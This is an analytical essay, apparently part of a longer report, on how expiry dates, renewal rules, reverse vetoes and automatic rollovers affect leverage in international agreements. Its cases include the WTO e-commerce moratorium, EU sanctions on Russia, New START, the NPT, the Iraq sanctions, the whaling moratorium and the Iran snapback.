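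Brazil gave three reasons for its objection, according to Goh (2026), in *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, published by an advocacy group critical of American policy. A five-year extension would break with the practice of two-year renewals, nobody had defined electronic transmissions, and a longer moratorium would limit developing countries' control over their digital policy. Diplomats said instead, in Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil's objection pushes crunch WTO talks down to the wire* (2026), that Brazil was protesting against the lack of progress on agriculture, which its foreign minister had complained about the day before. The think tank Bruegel considers this the most likely explanation.

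Members other than Brazil also linked the moratorium to other issues. Bruegel reports that the United States would accept a plan for reforming the organisation only if the moratorium lasted more than two years. According to Goh, Washington apparently told African governments that their trade preferences in the American market depended on their support for a permanent moratorium. Colombia, Bangladesh and India wanted to tie any extension to a separate moratorium on certain intellectual property complaints. Colombia proposed a three-to-six-month extension to allow more work, but two members would not agree.

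The American trade office blamed Brazil and Turkey for the failure. *MC14* (Kanth, 2026) reports that many other countries blamed the United States for insisting on permanence and then on a long extension. The two accounts are compatible because any extension requires consensus, so the moratorium lapses if some members refuse four years and others refuse two.

With two-year terms, Brazil could have raised agriculture again in 2028 and 2030. But the United States wanted the moratorium to continue without having to bargain for it at every conference.

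If Brazil was trying to win concessions on agriculture, it had little leverage over the United States. Keith Rockwell, a former WTO official, told GDN Online that the attempt failed because the United States was no longer so invested in the WTO. The United States already had promises from dozens of countries, including nearly all its main trading partners, not to tax its digital exports, so it would lose much less from a lapse than it would have without them. Brazil would regain the freedom to charge duties.

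The conference ended without an agreement, and the moratorium lapsed. At a meeting of the organisation's General Council in May, Turkey accepted a four-year extension, but Brazil apparently still refused to go beyond two, according to the Third World Network. The United States and 18 other members then pledged to keep electronic transmissions duty-free among themselves from 8 May. GDN Online's *US and 18 WTO members reach e-commerce duties consensus* reports that the head of the International Chamber of Commerce welcomed the pact but said it was no substitute for an agreement covering the whole organisation.

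*WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the General Council met again in October 2026 without deciding on the moratorium. Another group, of 67 members, has negotiated a wider agreement on electronic commerce that also bans these duties. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which the group does not have. The European Union says the WTO's director-general may act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the authentic text, but the United States disagrees (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026).

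The lapse did not impose any duties; each government would still have to decide to charge them. The moratorium had lapsed before, after the Seattle conference collapsed in 1999, and members restored it two years later. The end of an AI halt would likewise not start any training run, though it would leave governments free to allow one. But the 19 members can keep most of the benefits of duty-free trade among themselves even if Brazil introduces duties, while a smaller group might not be able to preserve the benefits of a halt.

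### Hungary and the European Union's sanctions

Most of the European Union's economic sanctions on Russia last six months at a time, and all 27 member states must agree to renew them. The asset freezes and travel bans on individuals are renewed on a separate six-month cycle. The Union therefore needs Hungary's consent four times a year, and Viktor Orbán's government repeatedly asked for something in return.

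In January 2025 Hungary threatened to block renewal of the economic sanctions. Ukraine had just stopped Russian gas from crossing its territory, and Hungary wanted help with its energy supply. Hungary agreed to the renewal after the European Commission, the Union's executive, offered assurances on energy security. In March Hungary asked for several people to be removed from the sanctions list. The Council, where the member governments vote, removed four of them and renewed the measures against more than 2,400 other people and organisations.

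Hungary won only small concessions for renewing sanctions that most governments considered essential, partly because it also had something to lose. It depended on the other EU members for money and for cooperation on other matters, so ending the sanctions altogether was risky. Making a modest request a few times a year gave the other governments less reason to retaliate or look for a way around the unanimity rule.

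About €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets were in the European Union, most of them at Euroclear, a financial institution in Brussels. One member could have released the whole sum by refusing to renew the sanctions. In 2024 the European Commission suggested renewing the sanctions on these assets every 36 months instead of every six, to make a large loan to Ukraine more secure. Changing the term also required unanimity, and Hungary refused to decide before the American presidential election.

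The question became more urgent in 2025, when many governments wanted to use the assets to support a much larger loan. Belgium, where most of the money was held, feared that it would be liable if the sanctions lapsed and Russia demanded its money back. On 12 December the Council used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provision for economic emergencies, to ban the return of the assets. This required only a qualified majority, normally 55 percent of the member states representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban but could not stop it.

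The ban continues without six-monthly renewal until the Council decides that the conditions for lifting it exist, including an end to Russia's war and reparations for Ukraine. A qualified majority can also repeal it, so no single government can use a reverse veto to keep it in place. Hungary objected that the Council had used an emergency provision to avoid the unanimity that foreign policy requires. A state that relies on a renewal rule for leverage may lose that leverage if the others consider the stakes high enough to find a different legal basis that does not need its consent.

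The Council applied this solution only to the central bank's assets and left the other sanctions subject to unanimous renewal every six months. The loan that had prompted the change did not go ahead. A week later, EU leaders instead agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost.

### New START

New START, the successor to the nuclear arms treaty that lapsed in 2009, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years and could be extended by up to five more.

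Russia was willing to extend New START for five years without conditions. In 2020 the Trump administration sought concessions in return for agreeing to an extension. It wanted China included in a future agreement, and it wanted an immediate freeze on all American and Russian warheads, including the shorter-range weapons that New START did not limit. China refused to join because its arsenal was much smaller. In October Russia proposed a one-year extension and then offered to freeze warheads during that year, provided that the United States asked for nothing else. The administration also wanted to agree on how to verify the freeze, and the two sides did not reach a deal.

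Russia had good reason to wait, because Joe Biden, who favoured extension, won the presidential election in November and would take office 16 days before the treaty expired. He then accepted a five-year extension on unchanged terms, and it took effect on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline. The United States had therefore gained nothing by withholding its consent. A government that withholds renewal has less leverage if the other side expects a more accommodating one to replace it before the deadline.

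When New START approached its second expiry date, it did not provide for a further extension, so Russia and the United States could not renew it under its existing terms. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would continue to observe the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The two governments made no formal agreement to do so, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead.

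### How common are contested renewals?

Routine renewals usually pass unnoticed, so a handful of well-known disputes can show how governments use renewals as leverage, but not how often. The Council had renewed the North Korea panel for 14 years without a dissenting vote before Russia's veto. The European Union had renewed its economic sanctions on Russia more than 20 times by the end of 2025 without letting them lapse.

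Counting vetoes and lapses would also understate how often states use renewals as leverage, because a state that gets what it wants before the vote has no reason to block the renewal. For example, the Council renewed the individual sanctions unanimously in March 2025, but only after removing the four names.

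## What is lost when an agreement has no expiry date?

When states leave out an expiry clause, they give up an easy way to correct mistakes, and they probably take longer to reach agreement. Dissatisfied members also lose a date on which the others would need their votes to renew the agreement. If ending it takes a large majority or the consent of every veto holder, a minority can keep it in force against the wishes of the rest. The United States had this power over the United Nations sanctions on Iraq, and opponents of whaling still have it over the moratorium on commercial whaling.

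### Why states choose end dates

Governments sign agreements without knowing how much they will gain from them. Suppose a coffee-exporting country expects a trade agreement to be worth 5 units a year for the first five years. After that, it expects a shift in prices either to raise the gain to 15 or to turn it into a loss of 5, with equal chances of each. The average gain is still 5, but a cautious government may refuse to sign a permanent agreement because it could be stuck with the loss. If the agreement ends after five years, the members can bargain again once they know how prices have changed.

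Koremenos uses a formal version of this argument to predict that states will use end dates more often when they are more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk, and less often when end dates are burdensome, for example because renegotiation takes a lot of time and effort. Data from her random sample of agreements strongly supported these predictions. She also notes that states may not commit themselves at all if they expect changing circumstances to alter what they gain from an agreement. The doubts of Italy, West Germany and Sweden about a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty fit this point well.

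Members also learn about the agreement itself during a first term. Inspections may turn out more intrusive than expected, or one member may gain far more than the others. An end date helps a disappointed state more than an exit clause does, because it reopens the terms for everyone, while an exit clause only lets the state choose between leaving and staying on the old terms.

Insurance is only part of the explanation. *Design in Context* (2014) reanalyses Koremenos's data to account for whether the partners already had agreements with each other, a factor she had left out. Those that did were more likely to set an end date, and less likely to include an exit clause or let a third party settle disputes. The effect of uncertainty also depended on this history. One possible reason is that states with a record of successful cooperation worry less about being able to renew.

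### Do end dates speed up negotiations?

Fearon's model predicts that the longer states expect to be bound by terms, the longer they will hold out over them. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested this prediction in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, using a random sample of agreements on different issues. Agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as finite-term and other short-term agreements. The paper concludes that negotiators face a choice between a quicker deal and a potentially more durable one.

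The comparison does not prove that the end dates caused the difference, because negotiators choose the duration and may choose short terms for matters that are easy to settle anyway. A government selling surplus cotton for a year has less to discuss than one drafting a disarmament treaty. If it has sold cotton to the same buyer before, it can also copy most of the old text. Partners with earlier agreements may therefore bargain faster whether or not they set an end date, and they also use end dates more often. A statistical study can adjust for the subject of an agreement, but much less easily for how difficult the negotiators expected the talks to be.

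The bias could also run the other way. If negotiators add an end date to rescue stalled talks, some of the slowest negotiations will produce finite agreements, and the true effect will be larger than the measured one. The sample also excludes talks that never produced an agreement, some of which may have failed because one side insisted on permanence.

Even if an expiry date makes an agreement quicker to negotiate, it saves time only in the first negotiation. Suppose a permanent agreement takes two years to negotiate, while a five-year agreement takes one year plus six months of talks at each renewal. After two renewals, the members will have spent as long bargaining as they would have on the permanent agreement, and they will have faced two deadlines at which one member could have held up the rest.

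### The Non-Proliferation Treaty after 1995

Before 1995, non-nuclear states could press for disarmament at the five-yearly review conferences and, with more leverage, in the run-up to the vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) describes a flurry of concessions just before the 1995 conference. In the test-ban negotiations, some of the nuclear powers dropped their unpopular demands for safety-test exceptions and an easy way out after ten years. All five made declarations about not using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, and further weapons withdrawals were announced.

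After the treaty became permanent, the same governments seemed to regret having agreed to so much. At a preparatory meeting in 1998, they appeared to resist any new mechanism that others might use to press for disarmament, according to the Acronym Institute. Kimball and Rydell (2020) recount in *The NPT in 1995* that the parties did agree on 13 practical steps towards disarmament at the 2000 review conference and on 22 disarmament actions in 2010. At the other four conferences since 1995, the parties failed to agree on a substantive final document.

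| Review conference | Agreed final document | Main dispute | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | | |
| 2005 | No | The status of earlier disarmament promises, Iran and the Middle East | The United States, Egypt and Iran, among others |
| 2010 | Yes | | |
| 2015 | No | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada |
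| 2022 | No | References to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russia had occupied | Russia |
| 2026 | No | A paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme | The United States and Iran could not agree, and the president did not ask for a decision |

In 2005, delegates spent more than half of their four weeks on the agenda and other procedural questions. The United States did not want the conference to measure it against the promises of 2000, Egypt insisted on those promises, and Iran resisted criticism of its nuclear programme. The 2015 dispute grew out of the resolution on the Middle East that Egypt had won in 1995. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference on the region in 2012, but it never took place. CIRGOM, a research group at Laval University in Quebec, lists Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States as the states that could not accept the terms for negotiating a zone in 2015.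 *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) mentions only the United States.

The 2026 conference took place two months after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. The United States insisted that the final document criticise Iran. By the last day, the draft included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear facilities. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025.

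The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have put the draft forward and made one of the two governments object in public. Elbahtimy, an academic who watched the final day, calls this one of the president's most formidable levers in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), because no delegation wants to be seen as the sole spoiler. Viet decided not to use it, and later told reporters that since he had never asked for a decision, nobody had blocked consensus. The American representative nevertheless accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The United States then asked the conference to adopt the paragraphs on improving the review process separately. Russia and China opposed this, as did Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament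 looks even further away* (2026).

Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the last three conferences broke down over a regional issue. The objecting states were defending themselves or an ally rather than bargaining to advance or delay disarmament.

Not all these failures can be blamed on the 1995 decision. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, note that the review conferences of 1980 and 1990 also ended without a final declaration, when the treaty's future was still uncertain. Three of the first five conferences failed, counting 1995, compared with four of the six since. These numbers are too small to show that permanence made agreement harder, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran would have hindered agreement whatever the treaty's duration.

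### How much leverage is left at a review conference?

A single government can block a final document because the parties adopt these documents by consensus. They do this by custom, since their rules require them to make every effort to agree but allow a majority vote if they fail. The parties have been unwilling to vote because a document would do little to change the behaviour of a nuclear power that had voted against it.

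Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters after the 2026 conference that the treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document. Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the last draft passed. A state can get a paragraph removed by threatening to block such a document, but the threat is unlikely to lead to the dismantling of any warheads.

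The nuclear powers can also use the consensus practice. Flatoff and Kimball report that in 2026 the five worked together, despite their other disputes, to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version no longer called for a successor to New START or a halt to producing fissile material for weapons. The drafters also removed the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, a principle that addresses the non-aligned states' main worry in 1995. The other parties kept a call for the nuclear powers to ratify the test ban treaty, over American opposition.

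They had less success with accountability. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear powers to discuss their progress reports in an open session during every review cycle. The last draft required this only in the next cycle, and in a "private plenary". The preparatory meetings have been no more useful as a source of pressure. Since 2000, the third meeting of each cycle has been meant to produce agreed recommendations for the review conference, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, it has never done so.

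Making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995 took leverage from a large bloc of states that had kept their commitments, but it left almost intact the leverage of North Korea, which other governments suspected of breaking its own. Any party may still leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. The next year, the United States and its partners promised it two power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 after that deal collapsed.

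### Did the non-nuclear states give up too much?

Critics of the 1995 decision can point to the poor record on the promises made with it. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force. Nobody has concluded a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. New START has expired, and China is expanding its arsenal quickly. Chatham House expects many non-nuclear states to conclude from the 2026 conference that the five powers now care about the Non-Proliferation Treaty only as a way to stop others from getting the bomb. If another extension vote had been approaching, the five might have been more careful to avoid giving that impression.

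Supporters of permanence reply that most non-nuclear states needed the treaty itself. Rauf and Johnson argue that the nuclear powers lobbied too hard in 1995 because they underestimated how many governments had already decided that the treaty's survival served their own security. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. The European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* credits the treaty with slowing the weapons' spread and providing the legal basis for stronger inspections. Other causes, such as American security guarantees, also kept the number low, but a treaty due to expire would have given governments a reason to prepare for its end.

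Judging by the history of the arsenals, the vote seems to have had little influence on disarmament. The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty entered into force in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986, even though the parties knew a decision on extension was coming. The total then fell to around 12,000, with much of the decline coming after the treaty became permanent. The end of the Cold War explains these figures much better than the duration clause does.

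The evidence of concessions just before the 1995 conference suggests that the non-nuclear states gave up leverage that was useful only shortly before each deadline. If the treaty had instead been extended for 25-year periods, they would have had one more deadline by now, in 2020. To use it, they would have had to threaten a treaty that most of them wanted to keep. Many have since looked for another way to press for disarmament. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

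### The reverse veto and the sanctions on Iraq

The Security Council imposed a nearly total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, with no end date. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out, the Council set conditions for relief in resolution 687. The ban on buying Iraqi oil and other exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Every 60 days, the Council would also review the ban on selling goods to Iraq.

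These reviews were much weaker than a renewal requirement, because the sanctions continued if the members could not agree, and any permanent member could veto a decision that Iraq had met the conditions. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein remained in power, and President Clinton took a similar position in 1997. Resolution 687 did not require a change of government, but the United States could in effect add that condition by refusing to agree that Iraq had met the others.

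France, Russia and China increasingly favoured easing the embargo as the decade went on and ordinary Iraqis suffered, but they could not do so against American and British opposition. The United States and Britain never had to cast a veto, because nobody put a resolution to lift the sanctions to a vote when it was sure to fail. Iraq also had less reason to cooperate with weapons inspectors if it believed the embargo would continue whatever they found. Saddam Hussein had other reasons for obstructing them, so it isn't clear that a credible offer of relief would have changed his conduct.

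The American international lawyer David Caron described this problem in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), the article that made the term "reverse veto" familiar. He thought reverse vetoes damaged the Council's legitimacy, and proposed that the Council, when it adopts a measure, write into the resolution how the measure will end. Without such a provision, members who foresee a reverse veto may hesitate to approve sanctions at all.

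Part of the Iraq sanctions regime did have to be renewed. From 1996 the Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods under the oil-for-food programme, which it authorised for about six months at a time. When the programme came up for renewal in 2001, the United States and Britain wanted to replace the broad restrictions on civilian imports with a list of goods that needed checking. Russia, whose companies had large contracts in Iraq, threatened to veto the plan. The Council extended the programme on unchanged terms and adopted a revised list only in May 2002. The programme's short terms gave Russia some leverage, although the lack of an end date for the sanctions themselves gave leverage to the United States.

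The positions reversed after the American-led invasion in March 2003. The United States now wanted the embargo lifted so that Iraq could sell its oil freely. Russia, which had argued for years for lifting the sanctions, insisted that UN inspectors first confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons. The United States needed Russian and French consent to end sanctions it had long kept in place. On 22 May the Council lifted the trade sanctions by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent. The United States accepted a larger UN role in Iraq than it had first proposed, and a six-month extension of the oil-for-food programme, under which Russian companies still had contracts to complete.

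France used the reverse veto more openly later that year. Libya had agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and Britain proposed that the Council lift its sanctions. France threatened to block this until Libya increased its much smaller payments for the bombing of a French airliner in 1989. Libya agreed in principle to pay more, and on 12 September France abstained. The sanctions had no expiry date, but France could still use hold-up by delaying a release that the other members were ready to grant.

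By then the Iraq experience had changed how the Council wrote some of its sanctions. In 2000 it limited an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to 12 months and a ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone to 18 months. The embargo lapsed on schedule in May 2001, after the two countries had made peace, and no permanent member could prolong it alone. But members disagreed about whether to make time limits the general rule. Supporters wanted to avoid another Iraq, while the United States worried that governments under sanctions would wait for them to expire. A working group that the Council set up in 2000 failed to settle the question.

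The Council has used both forms since then. In December 2000 it put a one-year limit on new sanctions against the Taliban, but after the September 2001 attacks it replaced them with measures that it would review but that had no expiry date. It also left the sanctions on North Korea without an end date. In 2015 it deliberately used the reverse veto in a "snapback" procedure that let a single state restore the Council's sanctions on Iran.

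### The whaling moratorium

A measure without an expiry date can be hard to end even where nobody has a veto. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Many members saw this as a pause. The Commission was to complete a comprehensive assessment of the decision's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and then consider setting other limits. But the limits would stay at zero unless the Commission agreed on new ones.

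Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes cast for and against. The opponents of whaling needed that majority to start the moratorium, but they now need just over a quarter of the votes to keep it. In 2006 the Commission adopted a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The moratorium stayed in place because lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. Its supporters see the three-quarters rule as a strength, since whales breed slowly and a narrow majority could do lasting damage in a few seasons. Whaling countries complain that the Commission has turned a temporary measure into a permanent ban without deciding to do so.

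The convention gives dissatisfied members a way around the rule. A country that objects to a decision in time, normally within 90 days, is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds in American waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it.

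Japan had given up its exemption and could not get it back while it remained a member. For three decades it hunted whales under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan replaced the programme with a smaller one. In September 2018 it proposed that the Commission allow some commercial whaling again and make catch limits easier to change. The Commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. The proposal would have failed under simple majority rule too, but it needed three-quarters of the votes, or 51 of 68, which Japan had no realistic prospect of winning.

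Three months later Japan announced that it would leave. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and its whalers began hunting commercially the next day, with a quota of 227 whales for the rest of the year. The withdrawal did less damage to the moratorium than it might have, because Japan confined the hunt to its own waters and stopped whaling in the Antarctic, where it had killed 333 whales the previous season. But the Commission lost its authority over one of the few countries that still wanted to hunt. Of the three countries that have hunted whales commercially in recent years, Norway is exempt through its objection, Iceland through its reservation and Japan because it left.

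## How can an agreement be time-limited without depending on one state's consent?

Drafters can set a deadline without letting any one member end the agreement on that date. They can allow a majority to renew it, let it continue unless enough members object, or keep it in force until a replacement is ready. These designs reduce the leverage of a single state that refuses to sign, but some of that leverage passes to blocs of members, states that like the existing terms, and whoever can hold up appointments and budgets.

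### Renewal by a majority

An agreement that a majority can renew still lapses if the members reach no decision, but blocking renewal takes a group large enough to deny that majority. Article X.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had this rule, and the European Union relied on a qualified majority in 2025 to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen. Both measures continued despite a minority's objections.

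The required majority determines how large the bloc must be. Among twelve members with one vote each, six can block a simple majority, five can block a two-thirds majority and four can block a three-quarters majority. A higher threshold makes it harder to outvote states on something vital to them, but also makes it easier for a small group to hold out together for payment. The European Union limits this risk by requiring at least four governments for a blocking minority. Without that condition, Germany, France and Italy could stop a decision alone, because together they have well over 35 percent of the Union's population.

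Majority renewal is much easier to write into a new agreement than to add to an old one, because any state that already has a veto must agree to give it up. The Security Council could adopt majority renewal for its own mandates only through an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Governments that want to get around a veto in the Council therefore look for another body to do the work.

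### Giving the task to another body

In 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three drafts that would have extended its mandate. The last, proposed by Japan, would have extended it by only 30 days. The investigation ended, although the ban on chemical weapons remained in force.

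FIDH's *Safeguard Chemical Weapons Treaty*, a statement from human rights campaigners, urged governments to let the OPCW fill the gap. No member has a veto in the OPCW's conference, which can decide matters of substance by two thirds of the votes cast for and against if it cannot reach consensus. Sanders-Zakre's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018) reports that the United Kingdom and 11 other countries requested a special session in May 2018, and that more than 64 countries supported the request. On 27 June the conference adopted OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which tasked the organisation's staff with identifying those responsible for attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control. The conference rejected all five amendments that opponents had proposed.

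The proposal passed comfortably because the rules counted only votes for and against, and the 82 votes in favour were 77 percent of these. If abstentions had counted, the share in favour would have been 62 percent and the proposal would have failed. It would also have failed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule, which required a majority of all parties, because 97 of the OPCW's 193 members would have had to vote yes.

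Moving the task restored the investigation, after a gap of more than a year. The new investigators began work in 2019 and concluded in 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council then voted to condemn the attacks, HSToday reported, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

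The OPCW cannot, however, impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Only the Security Council can, and Russia still has a veto there. Russia also disputed the OPCW's right to assign blame, and its envoy questioned the organisation's future after the vote, according to Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018). Votes at the OPCW, once rare, became common, which is a real problem for an inspectorate that needs cooperation from the states it inspects. The method also requires that a body with the right members and enough legal authority already exist.

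### Rollovers that need no vote

A state that can block a full renewal can usually block a technical rollover too, as Russia did with Japan's 30-day draft. A rollover also favours the states that like the existing terms.

Drafters can avoid this vote by writing the rollover into the agreement. If the European Union has not adopted a budget by 1 January, for example, it can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month until it does. Its predecessor, the European Community, did this for the first half of 1980, after the European Parliament rejected the budget. No government can stop the Union's work by refusing to agree, but the lack of money for anything new gives all sides a reason to settle.

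A similar clause could extend an agreement from December to June if its members fail to decide in time. If the clause applied only once, they would face the same choice six months later. If it applied as often as necessary, the expiry date would hardly matter, and states that liked the existing terms could let the talks drag on.

### Automatic renewal

Most bilateral investment treaties renew automatically. In them, two countries promise to protect each other's investors and usually let them bring claims before international arbitrators. *International Investment Policymaking in Transition*, a 2013 paper by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted more than 2,860 of these treaties. Most had an initial term of 10 or 15 years. About 80 percent then continued indefinitely, but either party could end them at any time by giving notice. A smaller group continued for further fixed terms,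 and a party could end them only at the end of a term.

A government that wants to leave a treaty in the smaller group usually has to give notice 6 or 12 months before the term expires. If it misses the deadline, it stays bound for another full term. In September 2012 South Africa gave notice that it would not renew its treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, which was due to expire the following March. It planned to end treaties with other European countries too, because missing the deadline would have extended most of them by ten years or more.

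Either party to a two-party treaty can end it by objecting. Ecuador ended nine of these treaties in 2008, and India later gave notice to end more than 50.

Most investment treaties also have a *survival clause*, which keeps their protections in force after one party ends the treaty, typically for another 10 or 15 years. This protects the investments most exposed to hold-up, such as mines and power stations. UNCTAD points out that a government can still give notice to bring the other side back to the negotiating table. However, doing so mainly threatens future investments. The drawback is that a government that regrets the treaty may remain bound by it for more than a decade after leaving.

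In an agreement with many members, drafters can require several objections to stop renewal. One option for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 would have required a majority of the parties to object. The strictest version is *negative consensus*, in which a decision takes effect unless everyone agrees to reject it. The World Trade Organization adopts trade dispute rulings this way, so the losing government cannot block a ruling unless the winner also agrees to reject it. Some Security Council sanctions committees have also used negative consensus to avoid paralysis, according to *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020). Applied to renewal, negative consensus would make an agreement almost impossible to end by vote, because a single supporter could keep it going for everyone.

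### Continuation until a successor is ready

An agreement can also remain in force until its members replace it. The ban on mining in Antarctica works like this under the 1991 Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement attached to the Antarctic Treaty. The procedure for lifting the ban changes in 2048, but the ban does not expire then. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the idea of a 50-year ban ending in 2048 a common misconception.

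Until then, lifting it requires the agreement of all the Consultative Parties, the countries that take part in decisions about Antarctica. From January 2048, 50 years after the Protocol entered into force, any of them can call a review conference. Under Article 25 of Centre for International Law's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), a majority of all the parties would then have to vote for the change, including three quarters (at least 20) of the 26 countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991. Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties would then have to ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones. Binding rules for deciding whether and how to allow mining would also have to be in force.

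Any of the 26 could therefore keep the ban in place by not ratifying. But Article 25 also limits how long one state can hold the others to the ban. If the conference adopts a change that has not entered into force after three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. A state that wants to mine cannot use this exit alone, because it must first persuade at least 20 of the original 26 to vote for a change.

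The ban came about because a few states refused to ratify an earlier agreement. In 1988 governments adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but it could not enter into force unless every country that claims territory in Antarctica ratified it. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon joined it in proposing a ban instead. The Antarctic Treaty's members reaffirmed the ban in 2016. That was a weak test of the ban, since commercial mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive and nobody has yet had a strong reason to demand it.

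A clause like this would have prevented the gap in nuclear inspections after START expired in 2009, because the old treaty would have stayed in force until the new one was ready. But whichever government preferred the old terms would have had less reason to hurry. The design best suits a measure that would do more harm by ending too early than by lasting too long.

### Review without an expiry date

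If an agreement has no expiry date, the meeting at which members review it becomes the deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences since 1995 have had little influence over the nuclear powers, partly because they produce only political declarations. A review can have more influence if it has the power to change members' obligations.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives its members this power. Scientific and technical panels report to the members at least every four years, and the members can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide for everyone, provided that the two thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Either group can therefore block a change by voting together. The members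 have tightened the limits several times, always by consensus. They had an unusual advantage, because industry found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals. If compliance had become more expensive, members would probably have used the majority rule more often and resented it more.

### How the Iran snapback worked

In the 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the Security Council's sanctions if Iran broke its promises, without needing Russia's or China's vote. Iran wanted the sanctions to end for good. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* therefore provided that the Iranian nuclear issue would leave the Council's agenda after ten years, on 18 October 2025, unless a participant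 in the deal had successfully used the following procedure by then.

1. A participant notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

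The Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so the United States, Britain or France could restore them with a veto. Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore the sanctions, but no such resolution was needed. Sievers and Daws point out that the sanctions would also return if the resolution to keep them lifted received too few votes. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected that the arrangement set a precedent for defeating the veto of all five permanent members.

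The United States tried and failed to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal. The remaining participants and the Council's president said the United States no longer had the right to use it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres declined to act because the position was uncertain.

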